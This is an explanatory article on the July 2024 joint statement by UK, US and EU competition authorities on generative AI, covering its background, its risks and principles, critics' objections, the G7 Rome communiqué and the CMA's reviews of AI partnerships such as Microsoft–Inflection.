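# The July 2024 joint statement on competition in generative AI by the UK, US and EU authorities

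## How four competition authorities came to generative AI, 2023 to July 2024

On 23 July 2024 the heads of four competition authorities, one British, one European and two American, published a short *Joint Statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*. They warned that a few large technology firms might come to control generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request), and they set out shared principles for keeping the market open. The statement created no law and opened no case. The UK signatory, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), said in a press release the same day that signing did not change how it was reviewing AI partnerships under merger law.

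A foundation model is the large system that such software is built on. A developer trains it on a vast amount of data, and the developer or its customers then adapt it to many tasks.

### The four authorities and their powers

Sarah Cardell signed the joint statement for the CMA as its chief executive. Jonathan Kanter signed for the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), and Lina Khan for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent US agency that shares antitrust work with the DOJ. Margrethe Vestager signed for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces competition law across the EU.

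All four authorities review mergers and bring cases against firms whose conduct harms competition, including the abuse of a dominant position, which American lawyers call monopolisation. They differ in who decides. The CMA and the Commission can block a merger or fine a firm themselves, and the firm can then appeal. The DOJ has to persuade a federal judge. The FTC can try a case before its own administrative judge, but it has to ask a federal court to stop a deal from closing in the meantime.

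The British and European merger rules also cover different deals. The CMA can review a deal that gives one firm "material influence" over another, while the Commission needs a change of control, which means "decisive influence". The CMA might therefore be able to review a minority stake that comes with a cloud contract when the Commission could not. This difference matters for AI because large firms have often invested in developers without buying them.

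The CMA can also investigate a whole market and adopt measures to make it work better, as it explained in its first report on the subject, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). It can do this without accusing any firm of breaking the law.

Competition cases take years, and by 2024 both the EU and the UK had added ex ante regulation, which sets conduct rules for certain large firms in advance. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission designates the biggest platforms as "gatekeepers", which must obey a fixed list of duties and bans. One ban stops gatekeepers from ranking their own services above rivals' services. The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024. The Act covers services including search engines, app stores, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but in July 2024 it did not list generative AI as a separate category.

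The UK Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024. It lets the CMA set requirements for an individual firm after finding that it has "strategic market status". The CMA (2024) explained in its AI strategic update that such a firm must hold substantial and entrenched market power, and a strategic position, in a digital activity. The CMA could not yet use these powers when Cardell signed the joint statement. The two US agencies had no comparable law.

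The four authorities also differ in their consumer protection roles. The CMA and the FTC both enforce consumer law, so their remit covers chatbots that mislead customers as well as mergers. The Antitrust Division has no such role, and the Commission leaves most consumer enforcement to national authorities.

### The AI stack

Competition authorities describe the AI industry as a stack (or value chain) of layers, each supplying the next. Chips provide computing power, which most developers rent from cloud companies. Developers combine computing power with data to make models. Other firms, or the developers themselves, build models into applications, which reach people through phones, operating systems, search engines and online marketplaces.

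The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024) and its earlier report show that Microsoft was present on every layer by the spring of 2024. It had announced its own AI chips and ran Azure, one of the three big cloud services. It held large stores of data and developed its own models, such as the small language model Phi-2. It had also put billions of dollars into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It built OpenAI's models into Copilot, an assistant that it placed in Office, Windows and Bing. A chart in the CMA's strategic update divides the field into nine activities and lists Google under eight of them and Microsoft under seven.

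A firm with this kind of reach can greatly help a young developer, but it can also decide, at several points, whether that developer gets computing power or customers.

### The CMA's two rounds of work

The CMA started first and published the most. It opened a review of foundation models in May 2023, took evidence from more than 70 organisations and published an exploratory report that September. It counted 160 models from dozens of developers but found no systematic figures on users or revenue that would show which of them led the market. For each question, it outlined a range of possible outcomes, some good for competition and some worrying, and it proposed seven principles to steer firms towards the better ones.

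Seven months later, in remarks that the CMA released on 11 April 2024, Cardell said that the authority had been "curious" when it started this work but now, "with a deeper understanding", had "real concerns". Developers had released more than 120 new models in the meantime, which on its face looks like healthy competition, but the CMA was troubled by who stood behind them. In its update paper of the same day, it reported over 90 partnerships and strategic investments that involved the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips.

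The paper sets out three risks:

1. Firms that control critical inputs, such as computing power, data and expertise, may restrict rivals' access to them.
2. Firms that are already powerful in consumer or business markets may use that position to distort customers' choice of AI services and to restrict competition in deploying models.
3. Partnerships between key players may reinforce or extend existing market power along the stack.

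One argument underlies all three. The largest firms can shape the new markets because they hold the inputs and the routes to customers. They also have a motive, because AI might displace the products that made them powerful, such as search and office software. A cloud company that owns a search engine, for example, could weaken both a rival model and a possible challenger in search by keeping computing power from a start-up. The CMA also saw a feedback loop, in which a firm with exclusive use of a leading model may attract more users, whose data then help to improve the next model.

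The CMA's view of partnerships was more careful than its headline risk suggests. It accepted that they can promote competition and may be essential to an independent developer's success. But it noted that some fell outside merger control, and that the parties may have structured some to do so. It listed features that would increase its concern: power over an input, highly capable models, power in the markets where firms deploy the models, and influence by one partner over what the other develops or sells. These concerns were about what firms could do, and the CMA did not find that any firm had broken the law.

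The update paper also carried the final principles, now six. JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models*, a legal commentary, explains the arithmetic: the CMA had folded "flexibility" into "choice". In substance they are:

- Access: developers can obtain data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restriction, and the first firms to arrive do not gain an entrenched advantage.
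- Diversity: customers can pick from a variety of models, open-source and closed, and the market sustains a range of business models.
- Choice: businesses and consumers can switch between services or use several at once, services are interoperable (they work together), and users can take their data with them.
- Fair dealing: firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct, such as favouring their own products or making customers take one product to get another.
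- Transparency: people and businesses know when they are using a model and what its risks and limits are.
- Accountability: developers and deployers take responsibility for what they control.

The CMA's principles include interoperability under choice, but the four authorities would make it a separate principle in July 2024. The CMA could only urge firms to follow its principles, though competition law already forbids most of the conduct that fair dealing rules out.

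The CMA backed them with casework under its existing powers. It was already investigating the cloud market, and since December 2023 it had been asking for views on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It now promised to use merger control more, partly to find out which partnerships the law covered. Cardell explained in her *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase* that some arrangements were so opaque that the CMA might need its merger powers just to understand them. By the day of the joint statement, the CMA had two more cases, one on Microsoft's arrangement with the start-up Inflection and the other on Amazon's with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

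### The American agencies and the Commission

The FTC had stated its theory of harm in October 2023, in a comment to the US Copyright Office. It said that the large incumbents controlled many of the inputs AI developers need, including cloud computing and training data, and might use that control unlawfully to entrench themselves. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024), a critical submission to the DOJ from a US research centre, quotes the passage.

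In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, including the agreements, the strategic reasons for them and any rights the investors had gained over the developers. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel answers for a study without alleging that anyone has broken the law. The FTC published the results a year later.

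The DOJ held a workshop on competition in AI with Stanford University on 30 May 2024 and invited written comments. Kanter said there that AI's need for data and computing power "can give already dominant firms a substantial advantage" (quoted by Manne and colleagues). A few days later the New York Times reported that the DOJ and FTC had agreed that the DOJ would lead any inquiry into Nvidia and the FTC would lead any into Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies make such arrangements because their antitrust powers overlap and only one of them investigates a given firm's conduct at a time. The agreement allowed investigations to proceed but was not a finding that the firms had done anything wrong.

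On 9 January 2024 the Commission issued a call for contributions on competition in generative AI, alongside another on virtual worlds. One of its questions, which Manne and colleagues quote, concerned the role of data in providing generative AI systems. The Commission also said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules. The CMA, the FTC and the Commission were therefore all asking about the same partnership within weeks of one another. Only the CMA had published a full analysis, while the other three authorities were still collecting facts.

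### Why they wanted to act early

The authorities were thinking about the 2000s and 2010s, when a handful of firms came to dominate search, social media and app stores, and most of the big cases and new laws arrived after those firms were entrenched. Cardell asked in her Washington speech whether authorities could or should have foreseen this better and responded faster, and answered "almost certainly 'yes'". Khan told the Financial Times in February 2024 that regulators were "still reeling from the concentration that resulted from Web 2.0", the era of large online platforms, and did not want to repeat the mistakes with AI.

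The economic case for acting early is that a market can "tip" when a service improves as more people use it. One provider pulls ahead, users follow, and a better product may no longer be enough to win them back. An authority that waits for proof of harm may then have to undo a nearly permanent lead. When it announced its first report, under the title *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the CMA concluded that it should help shape the market rather than wait for problems to emerge.

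Manne and colleagues thought that the authorities had learned the wrong lesson. They pointed out that ChatGPT was the most successful chatbot even though the platforms held far more data than OpenAI. In their view, threats of intervention could keep large firms out of AI markets and so remove a source of competition. ChatGPT's success is fair evidence against the idea that data alone determines which firms succeed. It is weaker evidence against the CMA's concern about partnerships, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and computers.

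### The G7 summits, 2019 to Tokyo

The four authorities already met regularly in a group made up of the G7 countries' competition authorities and the Commission. The University of Toronto's *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers' Meetings* lists all four as members. In June 2019 the group issued a "Common Understanding" on competition and the digital economy. It met again in November 2021 and in Berlin in October 2022, where it published a compendium of what each member was doing about digital markets. None of this was binding. The group first discussed generative AI in Tokyo on 8 November 2023.

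The G7's *Digital Competition Communiqué* (2023), agreed at the Tokyo summit, devotes several paragraphs to generative AI. The members named data, skilled staff and computing power as key inputs, and warned that developers who cannot get them may be unable to compete. They said that incumbents who control those inputs, or neighbouring markets, could harm rivals by bundling products, dealing exclusively, favouring their own services, or making acquisitions or partnerships. They also warned that pricing software might help firms collude, and wrote that inaction "can be especially costly in these markets".

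In April 2024 the CMA identified the same three risks, in the same order: inputs, neighbouring markets and partnerships. The CMA took part in the Tokyo summit seven weeks after publishing its first report, so the similarity is unsurprising, but it does not show who persuaded whom.

The G7 members were firm that existing competition law applies to AI and that their agencies have the authority to act on the harm it causes, with new AI laws as a possible complement. They were less sure whether current and new tools could deal adequately with generative AI, and wrote that this needed further discussion. They agreed to prepare another summit under Italy's presidency in 2024, and it took place in Rome on 4 October. The four authorities had published their joint statement ten weeks earlier, without the national authorities of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

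## What the statement of 23 July 2024 says, and the objections to it

The joint statement is less than three pages long. The four authorities begin by noting that their laws differ and that their decisions "will always remain sovereign and independent". They are cooperating because any harm in AI markets would probably cross borders, and they promise to share their understanding of the issues "as appropriate". They call AI a "technological inflection point", a moment when new technology may let newcomers overtake established firms, and they want to deal with any risks "before they become entrenched or irreversible harms".

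### The three risks

The authorities call the first risk "concentrated control of key inputs". The inputs they list are specialised chips, large amounts of computing power, "data at scale" and technical expertise. Suppose a start-up needs ten thousand chips for three months, and only three cloud companies, which all sell their own models, can supply them. Those companies could refuse, charge more, or ask for a stake in the start-up. Independent developers may also struggle to hire staff, since few could match the pay reported at OpenAI and Google. In April 2024 the CMA cited reports that OpenAI had offered Google's researchers up to $10 million a year, and that Google had responded with stock worth millions.

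The CMA had worried mainly that firms would restrict access to inputs. The four authorities added that such firms might gain "outsized influence" over what the industry invents. A cloud company can have that influence without refusing to supply anyone, for example by giving good terms to developers whose products complement its own and poor terms to developers whose products might replace them.

The second risk is that large firms entrench or extend their existing market power. For example, an office-software company might put its own AI assistant into every document its customers open. A rival assistant may be better, but customers would have to find it, pay for it separately and copy their work into it. The company would extend its power into a new market and also protect its old one, because an independent assistant might eventually have replaced the office software. The CMA had listed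 ways to do this, including pre-installation, technical bundling and better compatibility for a firm's own service.

The third risk concerns "arrangements involving key players", which the authorities think could amplify the other two. Suppose a start-up is building a chatbot that people might use instead of a search engine. The company that owns the search engine invests in the start-up, supplies its computing power and gets early access to its models. The start-up may benefit, but it now has less reason to compete with the search engine. Hiring can have a similar effect, and Cardell had warned in Washington about deals to hire staff that end up "similar to a full-scale acquisition". The authorities concede that some arrangements may not harm competition.

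### The three principles

Under "fair dealing", the authorities say that "exclusionary tactics" by firms with market power discourage other firms from investing and innovating. They don't define these tactics or give an example, but one would be a dominant cloud company selling scarce chips only to developers who promise not to use another cloud.

Interoperability would let a bank that had built a customer-service tool on one model switch to another without rebuilding the tool, so the supplier would have to keep competing for the bank's business. The authorities apply the idea to inputs as well as finished products. They also warn that they will closely scrutinise any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security, though they could still accept such a claim. For example, a phone maker might refuse, on security grounds, to let rival assistants read a user's messages.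 An assistant with that access could leak the messages, but the refusal also shields the phone maker's own assistant from competition.

"Choice" covers lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that customers stay with a worse product. For example, a company might have years of records in one cloud and face high charges for moving them. "Choice" also covers partnerships between incumbents and newcomers. The authorities want to make sure that these are not "sidestepping merger enforcement" or giving incumbents undue influence.

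The last part is about monopsony power, which is market power held by a buyer. If three AI developers buy nearly all the licences to news archives, a newspaper that rejects a low offer has few other buyers. It earns less and may publish less. The authorities say that a choice of buyers could limit this harm to "the free flow of information in the marketplace of ideas".

### Pricing software and consumers

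The authorities also warn of two risks that apply to AI of any kind. The first is that algorithms could help competitors share sensitive information, fix prices or collude in other ways. Hotels that feed their bookings and planned rates into the same pricing program, for instance, might stop undercutting one another without meeting. The second is unfair price discrimination that undermines competition. For example, a dominant firm could use AI to identify the customers most likely to try a new rival and offer discounts only to them, keeping the rival out of the market while everyone else pays the old price.

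The statement's section on consumers names the CMA, the DOJ and the FTC, but not the Commission, as having consumer protection authority. The DOJ has that authority as a department, though its Antitrust Division does not. The statement warns about firms that use consumers' data deceptively to train models, and says people should know, where relevant, when a product uses AI. It also raises the competition concern that a firm training a model on its business customers' data could expose their commercial secrets.

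### What changed from the CMA's version

The CMA presented the joint statement as the latest step in its own work on foundation models, and the resemblance is close.

| Subject | CMA, April 2024 | Joint statement, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Inputs, existing market power, partnerships | The same three, in the same order |
| Fair dealing | A principle, with examples | A principle, without examples |
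| Interoperability | Part of choice | A separate principle |
| Choice | A principle about switching and using several services | A principle that also covers partnerships and buyers of content |
| Access | A principle | No principle, though the first risk covers inputs |
| Diversity | A principle | A phrase under choice |
| Transparency | A principle | A sentence in the consumer passage |
| Accountability | A principle | Absent |
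| Monopsony power | Not among the three risks | In the introduction and under choice |
| Collusion through algorithms | Not among the three risks | A separate passage |

The four authorities did not adopt the CMA's consumer principles, transparency and accountability. None of them explained why, though the reason may be that the Commission took part as a competition enforcer.

The joint statement also does not mention open-source models, which developers release for others to download and adapt. These models are one of the main reasons to doubt that a few firms will control the market. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) had called them an important force for competition. It identified 52 of the models released since September 2023 as open-source and 21 as closed or limited.

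The four authorities also left out the CMA's figures and the names of the companies. The CMA had urged firms to align their practices with its principles, but the joint statement contains no direct request to firms.

### Legal weight

The British government's website files the joint statement under "Guidance", but the statement gives firms no instructions, sets no deadline, names no case and creates no body to follow up on it. The statement's principles are not legally binding, so an authority that objects to a firm's conduct still has to prove a breach of existing law. The FTC stressed in its press release that American decisions would remain independent, and the CMA noted that its merger reviews were unaffected.

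The law firm Squire Patton Boggs found "more meaning than meets the eye" in the joint statement, which it said marked a shift from enforcing competition law after harm to applying it beforehand. The promise to act before harms become irreversible supports this, but the authorities promised only to use their "available powers". Authorities reviewing mergers already had to predict what a deal would do. The rules that bind large firms in advance come from the EU and UK digital markets laws, both of which predate the joint statement. The firm itself credits those laws and notes that the US Congress had passed nothing similar. The joint statement did not change the tests that US courts apply.

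The authorities had already become more willing to investigate early, and the joint statement only described that change. The FTC, for example, had issued its orders on AI partnerships six months before. Squire Patton Boggs also called the text the "first collective articulation" of how these jurisdictions would approach AI. It was the first by these four authorities alone, but the G7 group to which they all belong had set out much the same concerns in Tokyo in 2023.

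### Are the harms speculative?

Daniel Castro, a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, accused the authorities of raising "speculative concerns" about a market that "remains competitive and dynamic". He accepted that anti-competitive behaviour by market leaders is a legitimate worry, but opposed "preemptive interventions based on worst-case hypotheticals".

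The joint statement announces no intervention. It describes risks as things that firms "could" or "may" do, and it calls competition questions in AI "fact-specific", which commits the authorities to looking at evidence case by case. Castro is right that the statement itself offers no evidence, though the CMA's papers document who owns and supplies what.

Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, went further in *U.S. Antitrust Enforcers Should Reject AI Interventionism* (2024), arguing that the three risks were "at odds with reality". He relied on *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024) by Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California. Barnett found that technically competitive newcomers could generally get funding, chips, cloud services, data and models. He judged that entry was "especially robust"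 in models and applications, and he thought partnerships mostly looked like efficient ways to combine one firm's money and computers with another's expertise. Abbott co-edited the book in which Barnett's study appeared, though that does not make its evidence wrong.

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, updated the case and compared early enforcement to the film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He listed leading suppliers in the US market at each layer of the AI stack as of August 2025:

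- Three firms sold the graphics chips used for AI, and six large technology companies had chips of their own.
- Four companies led in cloud computing.
- Eight independent developers and six large platforms offered general-purpose models.
- Eight companies offered chatbots, and image, video, music and coding tools each had a longer list or a similar one.

This is good evidence that a single firm had not captured models or applications, but weaker evidence against the first risk. A list of names does not show how much each firm sells, and Barnett calls his measure of concentration anecdotal. He also accepts that chips and cloud computing, two of the inputs that most concerned the authorities, have "significant entry costs". A market can have many model developers that all depend on a few suppliers.

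Barnett argues that developers typically partner with several platforms, so no single platform can shut out its rivals. That was less true of the most prominent partnership in July 2024, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

He also thinks the authorities have revived the unsettled theory of monopoly leverage, in which a firm uses its power in one market to take over another. Many economists doubt the simple version. If customers need both a cloud service and a model, a cloud monopolist can already charge as much as they will pay for the pair, so it may gain nothing by monopolising models too. It may even benefit from there being many cheap models, because they make its cloud more valuable.

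The argument works less well when the new product threatens the old one. In Barnett's own account of the US case against Microsoft, the government claimed that Microsoft had obstructed Netscape's web browser because the browser might have developed into a challenge to Windows. The authorities' second risk includes the same motive, as they worry that incumbents will "protect against AI-driven disruption". Barnett cites Apple executives who linked a fall in searches on Apple's Safari browser to AI tools. This shows that Google faces competition, but it also gives Google a reason to resist that competition.

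His broader claim is that leading digital firms often lose their position. Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm all lost their markets to smartphones running Apple's and Google's software. He adds that the share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. But his footnote shows that the share using Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012, rose from 52% to 62%. Facebook's owner kept many of the users through that acquisition, and the authorities feared that AI partnerships could protect today's incumbents in the same way.

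The critics have a stronger case about data. *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Truth on the Market, 2026) points out that data vary in quality and usefulness, so a huge collection of irrelevant material may be worth less than a small, well-chosen one. Goldstein and Salib argue in the *Minnesota Law Review* (2026) that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments, in which models learn by doing, rather than the largest stock of training data. "Data at scale" therefore looks like the weakest item on the authorities' list of inputs. Private data may still matter, for instance when an assistant needs a company's own records to be useful.

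### Are the principles too vague?

Abbott called fair dealing "a subjective standard" that officials could use to help favoured companies against more efficient ones. The authorities limit the idea to firms with market power and to tactics that exclude others, so it does not let officials judge fairness in general. But the CMA had given bundling, tying and self-preferencing as examples, and the four authorities made their version easier to attack by dropping them.

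In the same article, on the blog Truth on the Market, he gave several reasons to oppose mandatory interoperability. Rivals who have to agree on technical standards may use the contact to collude. Courts would have to supervise complicated products and would make mistakes. Other firms could "free ride" on a platform they had not paid to build, which would leave its owner with less reason to improve it.

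An authority would have to weigh these real drawbacks before imposing a mandate, but the joint statement contains no mandate. It says only that competition and innovation will "likely be greater" when products work together. Castro's narrower complaint, that the authorities never define interoperability, is harder to answer. They might mean common data formats, models that a customer can swap, or a right for rival assistants to use a phone's functions. Each would burden different firms in different ways, and the statement does not specify which they mean.

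Abbott also thought that promoting choice "in isolation" was meaningless, because competitive markets produce variety without officials deciding how much is enough. The CMA had partly anticipated this objection, writing that its six principles should work together and that effective choice needs a diversity of models and enough transparency for customers to compare them. The four authorities weakened that answer by keeping choice and dropping most of the other principles. But they did not propose to set the number of products, and their examples concern obstacles such as lock-in.

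Castro called the scrutiny of deals that are not mergers "misguided", and suspected that the authorities wanted to justify recent inquiries after the fact. But the FTC and the CMA had opened those inquiries under existing powers and did not need the joint statement to justify them. Such deals also merit scrutiny because influence over a developer can matter even when it falls short of legal control. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* recommends examining AI partnerships closely even when they fall below the usual merger thresholds. Castro's objection to scrutiny therefore fails. It would have more force if the authorities had presumed that partnerships are harmful, but they did not.

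Barnett thinks the market for content has a different problem, which is that AI developers have copied protected work on a wide scale. He thinks stronger copyright enforcement would let creators charge for that work. The authorities' concern about monopsony power could still apply. Without an enforceable right, publishers have nothing to sell, but even with one they may face only a few buyers.

### What would market power cost?

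Abbott complained that the authorities ignored AI's benefits, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. The joint statement does acknowledge AI's "transformational potential", but gives no figures. It matters more whether gains of that size would reach the public if a few firms controlled the supply of AI.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025) study that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton have both served as chief economist of the DOJ's Antitrust Division. They see concentration in advanced chips and among model providers, and note that incumbents control many of the channels through which applications reach users. This largely matches the first two risks the authorities identified.

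Their main model describes a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one sector can adopt AI, and those that do stop employing less-skilled workers, who have to find jobs in the other sector. The monopolist charges each adopting firm an access fee and a further fee for every unit it produces. The model compares national welfare with AI to welfare without it:

$$\frac{W_{AI}}{W_0}=\left(\frac{m_0}{m_{AI}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\alpha/(\sigma-1)}\left(\frac{Y_{AI}}{Y_0}\right)$$

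Here *W* is welfare, *m* is the cost of making one more unit in the AI-using sector, and *Y* is national income. A zero marks the economy without AI. Households spend a share *α* of their income on that sector's products, and *σ* measures how easily they switch between them. *F* is the fixed fee each firm pays at home, and *φ* is the monopolist's access fee.

The first term is the gain from cheaper production, which shrinks as the usage fee rises. The second term falls when the access fee discourages firms from entering and people have fewer products to choose from. If households spend half their income on the sector, *σ* is 3, and the access fee equals the domestic fee, the second term is about 0.84, a 16% loss before counting any gain from lower costs. The third term falls when payments for AI leave the country.

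The monopolist tends to raise its fees until firms are only just willing to adopt AI. If a government caps one fee, the monopolist may raise the other. Displaced workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Cheap AI first pushes them into crowded jobs at lower wages. If the price of AI then rises, firms keep using it, so the old jobs do not return, and the goods the workers buy cost more.

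The model assumes a monopoly and shows what it could do, so it does not refute Barnett's evidence on entry. Its assumption that the profits go abroad also fits Britain and the EU better than the United States, where many of the leading AI firms are based. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that open models and fast followers could keep prices down. Their paper does counter Abbott's use of the growth forecasts, because it shows that AI can be highly productive while most people gain little from it.

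They also accept that limiting monopoly profits too aggressively might weaken the incentive to innovate. Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power in AI might be good, since the industry is highly innovative despite having few firms. Their objection is a reason for caution about remedies, and the joint statement does not discuss the possible downsides of intervention.

Abbott predicted that the joint statement would reduce private investment "at the margin" and hurt American firms most, but he offered no estimate. Barnett later put the capital invested in independent developers of general-purpose models at about $98.7 billion by August 2025. That cumulative figure is hard to reconcile with a large deterrent effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Castro worried that competition enforcement could weaken the United States against China. Whether it would depends on what an authority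 does. It might slow a developer down by blocking a deal the developer needs for computing power, or speed it up by stopping a supplier from cutting it off.

Abbott wanted the FTC and DOJ to disavow the joint statement, which he blamed on a European regulatory mindset. But the American agencies had voiced similar concerns before they signed it. Disavowing it would have withdrawn a signal to firms and investors, but would not have removed any of the agencies' powers or ended any open investigation.

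## The Rome communiqué and the partnership reviews, July 2024 to March 2025

The G7 competition authorities and policymakers met in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024 to discuss AI. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, hosted 35 delegates in a closed meeting, according to its press release, *G7 Competition*. All four authorities that issued the joint statement took part, along with those of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

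The authorities had started a working group on AI earlier that year. The French Autorité de la concurrence (2024) described the group's paper as a summary of discussions held throughout the year. On the first day, the delegates used the paper to discuss enforcement and how to spot problems early. On the second day, they discussed regulation, starting from an OECD paper on how competition cases and ex ante regulation work together.

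They ended by issuing a non-binding communiqué. The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that it contained no specific enforcement actions or concrete policies.

### How the communiqué compares with the joint statement

| Subject | Joint statement, July 2024 | Rome communiqué, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When to act | Before harms become "entrenched or irreversible" | The same phrase |
| Key inputs | Chips, computing power, data, expertise | The same concern, with energy as a further bottleneck |
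| Existing market power | Large firms may extend it into AI | The same concern |
| Deals | Partnerships and investments | Also hiring deals that avoid merger review |
| Principles | Three | Six |
| Interoperability | Close scrutiny of claims that it harms privacy or security | The same warning |
| Pricing | Collusion and unfair price discrimination | Also surveillance pricing |
| Creators | Monopsony power | Also copyright |
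| Remedies | Not discussed | Discussed |

Energy is the simplest addition, because a developer that has bought thousands of chips can't train a model without the electricity to run them.

The G7 members addressed hiring, which the joint statement had not mentioned, and warned that a company might strengthen a dominant position by "acquiring critical talent". *Key takeaways from the G7 Competition Summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, called this warning innovative. It also noted that Vestager had spoken of "predatory hiring of talent" four days before the communiqué, and that the French authority had raised similar concerns.

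Surveillance pricing means using personal data, such as a customer's location or browsing history, to estimate what that customer will pay and charging accordingly. The joint statement had warned about price discrimination only where it undermines competition, but surveillance pricing can hurt customers even when no rival is involved.

Copyright widens the concern about monopsony power, because creators also lose out if developers copy their work without paying, as Barnett later complained.

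Remedies are the measures an authority imposes once it has found a problem, such as an order to share data or sell part of a business. If a remedy fails, correctly identifying the problem does little for competition.

Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) lists the six principles as fair competition, market entry and opportunity, consumer choice and interests, interoperability, innovation, and transparency and accountability. Three of these correspond to the joint statement's principles. Market entry resembles the CMA's principle of access, so the G7 members brought back several of the CMA's ideas from April and added innovation.

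The October communiqué's reference to "irreversible" harms and its warning about privacy and security claims probably came from the July joint statement, which contained both. The G7 had included neither in Tokyo the year before. The overlap in the three risks is weak evidence of the joint statement's influence, because the G7 had already named those risks in Tokyo.

It is also possible that the four authorities took the wording from the G7 working group, which was active throughout 2024. They were four of the group's nine authorities and could have used the same language in both places. Either way, the shared phrases do not show that the joint statement changed the views of the other five. The additions had other sources too. The Competition Bureau, for example, linked the G7's support for responsible AI to the Hiroshima Process, a separate set of G7 principles for advanced AI systems.

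### How hiring a team became a merger

A month before the Rome summit, the CMA had ruled on Microsoft's deal to hire staff from Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft announced the deal on 19 March 2024. It hired almost the whole team, including two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, but did not buy the company.

Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring, and it increased Inflection's line of credit. Inflection kept Pi and ownership of its technology, and appointed new managers.

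In the decision, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the authority first had to establish that the deal was a relevant merger situation. UK law set three conditions:

1. Two "enterprises" have come under common ownership or control.
2. The target has UK turnover above £70 million, or the two enterprises together account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK, and the deal adds to that share.
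3. If the deal is already complete, the CMA acts within four months of its completion or of the main facts becoming known, whichever is later.

An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it does not have to be a company. But the UK Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a firm could acquire separately on the open market. For example, a restaurant chain that hires ten cooks through advertisements has acquired bare assets. If it takes a rival's entire kitchen team and a licence to the recipes, and the team keeps cooking the same menu, it may have acquired part of the rival's business.

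Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. It said that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some employees had stayed or gone elsewhere. It also said that the licence merely protected the new staff from being sued for using what they knew, and that they now worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, while Inflection still controlled the future of Pi.

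The CMA looked at the economic result instead of the form of the contracts. It reasoned that AI products quickly become obsolete without a team to develop them, so the team is the core of the business. Microsoft had obtained a team that already shared projects, priorities and ways of working, which it could not have got by recruiting the same number of strangers. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise, and that the licence strengthened this conclusion.

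The deal's other terms weaken Microsoft's claim that this was ordinary recruitment. The job offers were conditional on Inflection agreeing to waive legal claims, and Microsoft had to lend some of the former staff back to help their replacements. The CMA's published decision omits most of the material from Microsoft's board papers about continuing Inflection's work, so the public can't check all of the evidence.

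Inflection did not meet the turnover threshold, so the CMA applied the share of supply test. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's supply on the basis that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI. It estimated the combined share at 60–70% of UK web visits to chatbots in February 2024, with Inflection contributing at most 5 percentage points. The data excluded app visits and some smaller chatbots. But the test only determines whether the CMA may review a deal, and the law gives the CMA wide discretion over what to measure.

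The CMA then found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition. Pi had a very small share of UK visits and had failed to increase or keep its users. It was designed to be emotionally intelligent, but rivals did not see that as much of a threat and could copy its features if customers came to value them. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had tried its model found anything that made it more attractive than established alternatives.

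The CMA cleared the Inflection deal on 4 September 2024. Castro had criticised the four authorities for scrutinising deals that were not mergers, but this one was a merger under existing UK law. The clearance is limited evidence against the joint statement's third risk, that large firms may use partnerships to neutralise competitors, because the CMA found that Inflection was a weak competitor. A similar deal with a stronger start-up could have a different result.

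### Anthropic, OpenAI and material influence

The CMA also examined three partnerships in which a large firm had invested in a developer without taking over its team. It found that none qualified for a merger review.

| Partnership | CMA decision | Outcome | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Cleared | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
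| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Did not qualify | Neither the turnover nor the share of supply test met |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did not qualify | Alphabet had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Did not qualify | Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control |

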